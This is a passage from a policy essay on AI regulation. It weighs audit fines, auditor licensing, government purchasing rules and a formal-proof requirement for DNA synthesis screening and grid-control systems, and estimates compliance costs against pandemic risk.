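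Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Levi and colleagues explain. A $3 million fine is probably enough to make a company hire an auditor, but it would not make one buy a $100 million proof. A law that required proofs would therefore need larger fines or the power to block deployment.

Audits could still reward verification. Illinois could follow the aviation regulators by requiring technical tests of safeguards and letting a developer submit a machine-checked proof in place of some of those tests.

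Other governments are taking similar steps. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which large frontier developers would hire federally licensed IVOs to audit them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered recommendations on licensing AI auditors, and that a second California law, AB 1405, bans unregistered ones. None of these measures appears to require formal proof, but they could help create a profession able to check such proofs.

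### Government purchasing

Trout and colleagues recommend that governments write effective private standards into their purchasing rules. An agency buying a payment agent has an easier choice than a regulator, because it only needs to know which failures would damage its own work. It could require proven limits on whom the agent pays and how much. At a 25% profit margin, $1 million a year in government contracts would cover the bill-paying firm's $250,000 gatekeeper, and the firm's private clients would get the same protection.

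This works only if agencies follow their rules, which they often failed to do with the most secure computers in the 1980s. It also doesn't affect companies that sell nothing to the government, so a developer that gives its model away could ignore the rules.

### A requirement for the most dangerous uses

A legislature could require proofs only where an accident might be catastrophic and the safety property is simple enough to state. DNA synthesis is a good candidate. A synthesis company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, and victims might not be able to trace the pathogen to it. Governments also know a lot about dangerous diseases, which would help them state the property. The rule could also apply to AI systems that control power grids.

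For DNA synthesis, the law might require a proof that every order goes through the screening program and that the machine makes nothing the program has rejected. These are properties of ordinary software, so companies could prove them with current methods. The proof can't show that the program recognizes every dangerous sequence, so the regulator would have to test that separately and update the tests as biologists learn more. Companies should remain liable for what the screening misses.

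A requirement could cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. If 50 companies each spent $1 million a year to comply, the total would be $50 million. That spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion by one in 20,000.

The requirement should apply to the company that owns the DNA synthesizer, whichever AI model its customers use. If it depended on the model, a customer could avoid it by switching to a freely copied one. A customer could still order from a country without the rule, so governments would need to agree on a common standard or restrict imports from companies that don't meet it.
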